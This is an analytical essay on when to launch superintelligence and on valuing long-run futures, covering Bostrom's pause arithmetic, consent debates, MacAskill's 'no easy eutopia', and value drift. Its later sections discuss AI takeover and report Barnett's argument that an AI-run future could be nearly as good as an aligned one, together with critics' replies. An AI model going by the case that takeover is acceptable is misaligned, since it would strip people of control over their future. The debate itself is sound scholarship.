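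Bostrom worries more about what a ban would do in practice. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so progress would be more explosive when the ban ended. Enforcing the ban could require a worldwide system of control, which might become oppressive or make the ban permanent. Pausing too early could also make people less willing to accept a pause later.

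Bostrom considers a voluntary pause by a leading company less risky, because it ends once a rival catches up. But for someone who thinks the risk is 99%, this is a serious weakness, since the rival may then launch. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of these side effects and acknowledges that calls for a pause could have good ones, such as more money for safety research. His list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good.

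### Counting future generations

On an impersonal view, people who might live in the future also count, and extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive because it also prevents all later generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future, which is as bad as raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

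The delay still has a cost, because something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year. If only humanity's long-run survival matters, the formula for the best launch risk is the same as for people who would become immortal, except that the yearly risk of extinction replaces each person's risk of death. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the two views give

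- 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 19% for people alive today, reached after about 9 years;
- 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 0.9% for humanity's survival, reached after about 38 years.

The two views therefore differ partly over whether the baseline is the death of individuals or of humanity. If nothing is done, each person alive today will almost certainly die within a century, while humanity could last much longer. But following the impersonal view would require a large sacrifice from people alive today, since close to half of them would probably die during a 38-year wait.

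A small concession to future generations could greatly reduce the risk of extinction. One critic of Bostrom's paper considered what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy. In the model with a 50% starting risk, a 10% yearly fall and no discounting, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9, which would cut the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, so people lose fairly little by waiting longer, while the risk keeps falling.

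Häggström sees much merit in concern for future generations but thinks arguing about it is an impractical detour. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. The figure rises to 10 billion if it includes the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future, according to one estimate by Bostrom. Häggström is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by such enormous numbers. He thinks people have enough reason to act if AI might kill them and their families within a few years.

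### Trading some lives for others

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that a launch would kill. A critic applies this reading to a superintelligence that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so by the same arithmetic the world should launch it. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think that a 97% chance of killing everybody is even worse, because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

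Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and he added the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also suggested that killing people might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. Some people, he added, object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

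These are fair points against reading the simple model as a recommendation, but the later models have the same problem to a lesser degree. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the undiscounted model is when the risk reaches 32%. The equivalent deal would kill nearly a third of humanity. It is also doubtful that a company launching such a system would merely be allowing progress to continue, since the company itself decides to launch.

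In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that, besides a long life, people want happy children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they understand. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He says the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, which he has left for later.

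That last answer seems too quick, because many people alive today want humanity to continue, and a person-affecting view that respects their preferences would have to count this one. It is less clear how strongly they want it. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom also says he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He regards it as one possible member of a moral parliament and thinks it is worth knowing how that member would vote.

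### If ordinary medicine improves

The projected status quo in these models is a world where people keep dying at today's rate. If medicine improved without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the wait. In the earlier example, halving the yearly death rate to 1 in 80 would raise the value of a ten-year wait from 990 to about 1,121 expected years, roughly the same as the value of launching now at 20% risk.

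Bostrom includes this possibility in his longer models. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately and the risk is 50%. If the death rate also fell at once to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. Even before death rates fell, if people were confident that a treatment for ageing would be ready in five years, most could expect to survive a much longer wait.

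A critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he discusses the pace of safety research in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, and that new treatments might be too expensive to help most of the world. He agreed that better medicine would justify waiting longer, as would better cryonics, which preserves bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving people later. His tables show how much a breakthrough would matter, but he gave no probability for one, so readers can't tell how much weight to give it today.

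### Who decides for the patient

A heart patient normally decides whether to have the operation, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, which he says suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000.

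His 2025 paper begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passengers. The driver asks them first, whereas the head of an AI company who risks everyone's life asks hardly anyone. The example shows why the passengers' answer matters, but it doesn't show that the risk of superintelligence is too high, because a life of 1,400 years is worth far more than five minutes.

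Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from AI, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying that limit to each new model separately. At 2% per release, extinction becomes more likely than survival after 35 releases. The same problem of small steps arises with marginal risk.

He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He doesn't require unanimity, because a single person could then block the technology, or almost any other large project. Bostrom apparently hasn't replied to him, but he answered a similar objection from Kulveit by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever decides. Bostrom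 also expects that the actual process will be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

That leaves open who should decide, and people's interests differ sharply. Suppose again that a ten-year wait would lower the risk to 10%. In the model, someone with 8 years left would do better with a launch now if the present risk is below 74%. For a child with 70 years left, the limit is 21%. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because sick, old and poor people have less to lose and can't wait as long, though a majority vote could go against them.

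Requiring consent to launch superintelligence but not to delay it treats waiting as the neutral baseline, even though people who would die during a long wait haven't consented to it either. This is partly justified because doctors need permission to operate but not to leave a patient alone. However, a ban also stops others from acting, which one supporter of faster development compares to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The comparison is less fair because a launch would affect everyone in the world rather than one willing patient.

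## Measuring the long-run future against the best possible one

How much humanity would lose by going extinct depends on how good its future would have been. William MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, that even if humanity survives, the future will probably fall far short of what was possible. He and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, score each future as a fraction of the best feasible one.

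On their scale, extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. They score other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two outcomes. For example, a future scores 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

### Surviving and flourishing

Let S be the chance that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly everything of value, and F the average score of the future if it does. The expected score is S × F. In MacAskill's illustration, which is close to his own view, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected score is 8%. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

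The general formula for this ratio is

S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F).

| Chance of survival (S) | Average score if humanity survives (F) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98 points | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90 points | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 9.9 points | 0.9 points | 0.09 |

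MacAskill gives the first three ratios. The last two rows show how much those ratios depend on survival being likely and surviving futures being poor. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that advanced AI will almost certainly end in disaster would be near the bottom row, where survival matters about eleven times as much.

No project could raise either the chance of survival (S) or the value of the future if we survive (F) all the way to 100%. If S is 80% and F is 10% of the best possible value, raising F to just 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival, but nobody knows which would be easier. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two aims have roughly similar priority.

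### No easy eutopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a rich, free and peaceful society, which many people would expect to score close to 1, could still lose most of its potential value through a single mistake that its inhabitants might never notice. In their example, which they call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and nature on Earth has recovered.

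One such mistake might concern digital minds. If people own them and treat them like any other software, vast numbers of them may have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds get full rights, including the vote, they may soon outnumber humans and run society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

Theories of wellbeing could also disagree more in the future than they do now. Today, better health and education help people according to nearly every theory. But an advanced civilisation could build minds that feel constant bliss and have no friends, knowledge or projects. Someone who thinks that only experience matters would regard anything else as a waste of resources, while someone who values friendship and knowledge would think these minds lacked almost everything that matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say who is right, but they argue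 that often no choice is safe on every reasonable view.

They call their conclusion "no easy eutopia", where a eutopia is a future that scores at least 0.9. To show how one flaw could do so much damage, they suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If five factors each score 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, their product is 0.59. If one of them falls to 0.1, the average is still 0.74, but the product drops to 0.07.

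In the toy model, each factor takes a random value, independently of the others. The average product of five factors is then 1/2⁵, or about 0.03. The next table shows how often a future would be at least half as good as the best feasible one, under these and other assumptions.

| How the five factors combine | Futures at least half as good as the best feasible one |
|---|---|
| Value is their average | 62% |
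| Value is their product, and they vary independently | 0.6% |
| Value is their product, and they rise and fall together | 13% |

Multiplying the factors makes good futures rare, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. That assumption may be too pessimistic, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also do better on other moral questions.

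Moorhouse and MacAskill also reach their conclusion without the toy model. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so the size of a civilisation matters greatly. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of what was possible.

People can avoid this result by holding that there is a limit to how good a future can be. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most such views are demanding in other ways. Suppose that a view adds up good and bad things separately and limits both totals, and that one solar system full of good things gets more than halfway to the limit. If only one part in 10²² of a civilisation spread over 10²² stars were bad, it would still contain a solar system's worth of bad things. That would put it more than halfway to the limit on badness too, so it would score less than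 0.5.

Views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit are easier to satisfy. But under them, a tiny change in a vast civilisation's balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a eutopia.

### Converging on good values, or trading

A small target is easier to hit if people aim at it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers design them. Perhaps people will likewise work out what makes a future good and then build it.

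The two authors doubt that most people will. People agree about health and wealth today partly because these help with almost any goal, and they may disagree much more once they have plenty of both. Moral reflection might even increase their disagreement, because people who start with similar views could reach very different ones after enough reflection.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes, but people might ignore advice that went against what they wanted. If there is an objective moral truth, it may seem so strange that few people would want to act on it. If there isn't one, people with different starting points would have no particular reason to reach the same answer. Greater wealth may not help much, since billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn each year.

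Trade seems more promising to them because only some people would need to have the right values. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants to fill the universe with as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the small group, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works much less well if both groups want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes.

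Threats could also ruin such deals, as they could in a bargain over everyone's extrapolated wishes. On views that give bad things much more weight than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the future's value.

These arguments have changed MacAskill's estimate. In an earlier book he put the average value of a surviving future below 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to about 10%, then settled on 5–10%. With an 80% chance of survival, the ratio more than doubles across that range, from 36 if F is 10% to 76 if F is 5%.

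### What the ideal adds to the comparison

Dividing the value of every future by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1,000 units, futures in which humanity survives are worth 100 on average, extinction is worth 0, and the chance of survival is 80%. One project would guarantee survival, and another would raise the average value of futures with survival to 125. Each adds 20 units of expected value, or 2% of the best feasible future, so the projects are equally good on either scale.

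Now suppose we learn that the best feasible future is worth 10,000 units. The two projects still add 20 units each, so they remain equally good. But the gain from making every surviving future the best feasible one rises from 720 units to 7,920, which raises MacAskill's ratio from 36 to 396. The ratio therefore measures how much room there is for improvement, which is useful for deciding what to research, but not which of two actual projects is better.

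The ideal can change the ranking if someone is unsure which moral view is right and averages several of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three views that someone considers equally likely.

| View | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Limits on both | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Limit on good only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

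Suppose a cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. A bold plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. The cautious plan's average score is 0.53 and the bold plan's is about −333.

But this scale assumes that the best future matters equally on all three views. The view with no limits and the view that limits only good things could instead agree on how bad the worst future is. To reflect this, we can multiply every score in the first row by 10,000. The cautious plan then averages 167 and the bold plan 1,667, so the ranking reverses. Rescaling people's preferences to combine them in one AI caused a similar problem.

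Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves consider it implausible to scale every view by its best feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to give the view that value has no upper limit less than a billionth of its previous weight, even in decisions that had nothing to do with other galaxies.

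The scale also requires that a person can consistently compare any two futures, and any gambles between them. Some people think certain futures are too different to rank, and no single scale can represent their view.

Even people who accept the scale may find its implications hard to believe. If common-sense utopia scores less than 0.6, a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, but add that it could still be wrong to take such a gamble with other people's lives. Someone who thinks the guarantee is better has to score common-sense utopia above 0.6. A lower score is no argument against their view, because it only restates the preference they reject.

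### A missing mood

Moorhouse has acknowledged a "missing mood" in this way of scoring futures. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one sounds barren, but it could be far better than today's world, and all the joy and freedom in it would be real. Suppose today's world, continued for as long as the alternatives, is worth 1 unit, common-sense utopia 1,000, and the best feasible future 10 million. The first two then score 0.0000001 and 0.0001, which both round to zero even though common-sense utopia is a thousand times better than today's world.

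One reader compared society to a ship at sea and asked why its crew should aim for a distant island that, by Moorhouse and MacAskill's own account, they will probably miss, when it might be better to improve the ship and look for calmer water nearby. Moorhouse replied that aiming for great futures is only a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, and that the two approaches would often lead to the same recommendations, such as preventing a few people from seizing power. But they could conflict, as in Simmons's example of the lower mountain that doesn't lead to the highest one.

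MacAskill doesn't want anyone to commit to a particular utopia either, because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", his term for a state from which society could find its way to a near-best future. A society in that state would probably face little risk of extinction, include many moral views and make collective decisions carefully. This makes the ideal less dangerous as a guide to policy, because nobody has to describe it first.

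### Futures worse than nothing

The toy model leaves out futures worse than extinction, because none of its factors can fall below zero. One critic calls this a major mistake. Humanity could spread suffering wildlife to other planets, mistreat digital minds on a huge scale or punish wrongdoers excessively. In such cases, making humanity more powerful could do harm.

Suppose that nine in ten surviving futures score 0.1 and the tenth is as bad as the best feasible future is good. The average is then

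0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.01.

Guaranteeing survival would now lower the expected score, but would raise it again if the terrible futures were prevented. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and don't consider them negligible. MacAskill thinks bad things should count perhaps four to ten times as much as good ones, but expects people to miss chances to do good more often than they create something bad. This is a reason to expect a positive average, but the average still depends heavily on how rare the worst outcomes are.

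### Comparing AI-run futures with actual people

MacAskill counts the future after a takeover by misaligned AI as roughly worthless, like extinction. The 2-point gain from guaranteeing survival depends on this assumption. If the whole 20% risk came from AI takeover, and AI-run futures were as good as human-run ones, preventing a takeover would add nothing to the long-run score, though it might save everyone now alive.

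Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues that an AI-run future could be about as good, from a total utilitarian point of view, as one in which AIs obey people. He thinks an AI-run future should be compared with what people would actually do with obedient AIs, whereas many arguments for alignment assume that people would pursue moral ideals.

He points out that a typical American household spends only about 3% of its money on gifts and charity, and that most people eat meat even though many dislike the suffering it causes. He therefore expects people to use aligned AI mostly for their own consumption. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings, and many have aims that conflict with this, such as preserving wild nature.

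Barnett also thinks unaligned AIs would be less alien than the standard example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. AIs learn largely from human writing, so they would probably absorb human ideas about what matters. He expects advanced AIs to be conscious, partly because consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans. Conscious AIs could get real satisfaction from goals that look pointless to us. He concludes that the value of alignment is very uncertain for a total utilitarian and could be close to zero. But he thinks alignment is clearly valuable for people alive today, because aligned AIs would protect them.

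One of his critics replies that ordinary consumption, whether by people or by AIs, may matter very little, because someone who deliberately creates good lives could produce far more value with the same resources. If this produces 1,000 times as much value and people spend 3% of their resources on it, that 3% provides about 97% of the total value. The comparison then depends on whether people or AIs would put more effort into deliberately creating good lives.

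In another critic's simple model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If humans control the future and each of those thousand sets gets an equal share of influence, your values get a thousandth of the future. An AI whose values were drawn at random from the million would give yours a millionth on average.

Barnett replies that this argument assumes concern for welfare is an accident of human nature. Barnett argues that if such concern comes easily to any intelligent, conscious being, an AI is as likely to have it as a person. The critic thinks this concern grew out of pleasure, pain and empathy in humans, and sees little reason to expect the same from current AI training. Neither has much direct evidence. But we know some humans want to create good lives and can only guess whether unaligned AIs would, so human successors seem more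 likely to do so.

Forethought argues that shared human preferences are too vague to lead people to the same precise idea of the best future. So even if people are a thousand times more likely than AIs to share someone's values, as in the critic's model, they might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what that person thinks possible.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has warned against thinking of AIs as humanity's children. He considers it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. He also separates the question of whether an AI's welfare matters from the question of whether its choices would lead to a good future. Sympathy for AIs can blur the two, but an AI could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to run the world.

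Christiano thinks the future could still have value if AI is unaligned. When pressed for a number, he guessed that what such AIs do could make up for about a quarter of the value we would lose by failing to align them, though he thought further reflection might move this to zero or above 90%. Using the one-quarter guess with MacAskill's figures, an AI-run future would score 2.5%, and removing a 20% risk of takeover would add 1.5 points instead of 2.

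He still strongly prefers aligned AI because people who stay in control can decide later to hand control to AIs, but probably couldn't take it back afterward. Barnett objects that a long wait would leave the decision to a new generation with its own values.

### Value drift

Value drift is the gradual change in what people care about. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses it to challenge the case for AI doom. He argues that if joyful minds are so rare that training would almost never produce one, and if beings with changed values would kill anyone weaker, then we should expect our own descendants to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker, because selection will change them too.

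In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz records a discussion between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace of the idea that values change as people adapt to their circumstances. Farming encouraged obedience and respect for authority, and as people grew richer they returned to some forager ways, including travel and democracy. On this account, AI may speed up a process that would have continued without it.

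Grace would mind some changes in preferences but not others. For example, she would be happy to like different foods, but she wouldn't want to lose the underlying preference for eating food she enjoys. She also gives the example of AIs that just want to make a profit, and Hanson answers that people already want that. But people also want many other things, and the worry is about AIs that want only profit.

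Value drift could matter as much as an AI takeover. As a rough calculation, suppose each generation keeps 90% of the previous one's values. After ten generations, 35% of today's values would remain, and after fifty, only 0.5%. An AI that started with half of our values and never changed would share more of them than our descendants would after seven generations.

However, this calculation treats every change as a loss. Freezing the values of 1800 would have preserved widespread support for slavery. It is also hard to tell how much of the change since then has been progress because, as Forethought points out, people naturally approve of the values they grew up with. An unchanging AI might therefore preserve our mistakes too.

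Hanson's argument shows that future humans are an uncertain baseline, but it doesn't make a takeover acceptable. In the comments on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, one reader points out that earlier generations wouldn't endorse drift in human values either. That makes drift another problem to solve, and a more urgent one if AI speeds up change. Another reader mocks the idea that, because human values will change anyway, we should be fairly relaxed about AIs murdering us within a decade.

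Human descendants also have the advantage of a biology that gives people strong tendencies towards certain values. These tendencies have survived great changes in culture, and AIs may not share them. But the advantage could shrink if people used genetic engineering or computer copies of their brains to redesign their own minds.
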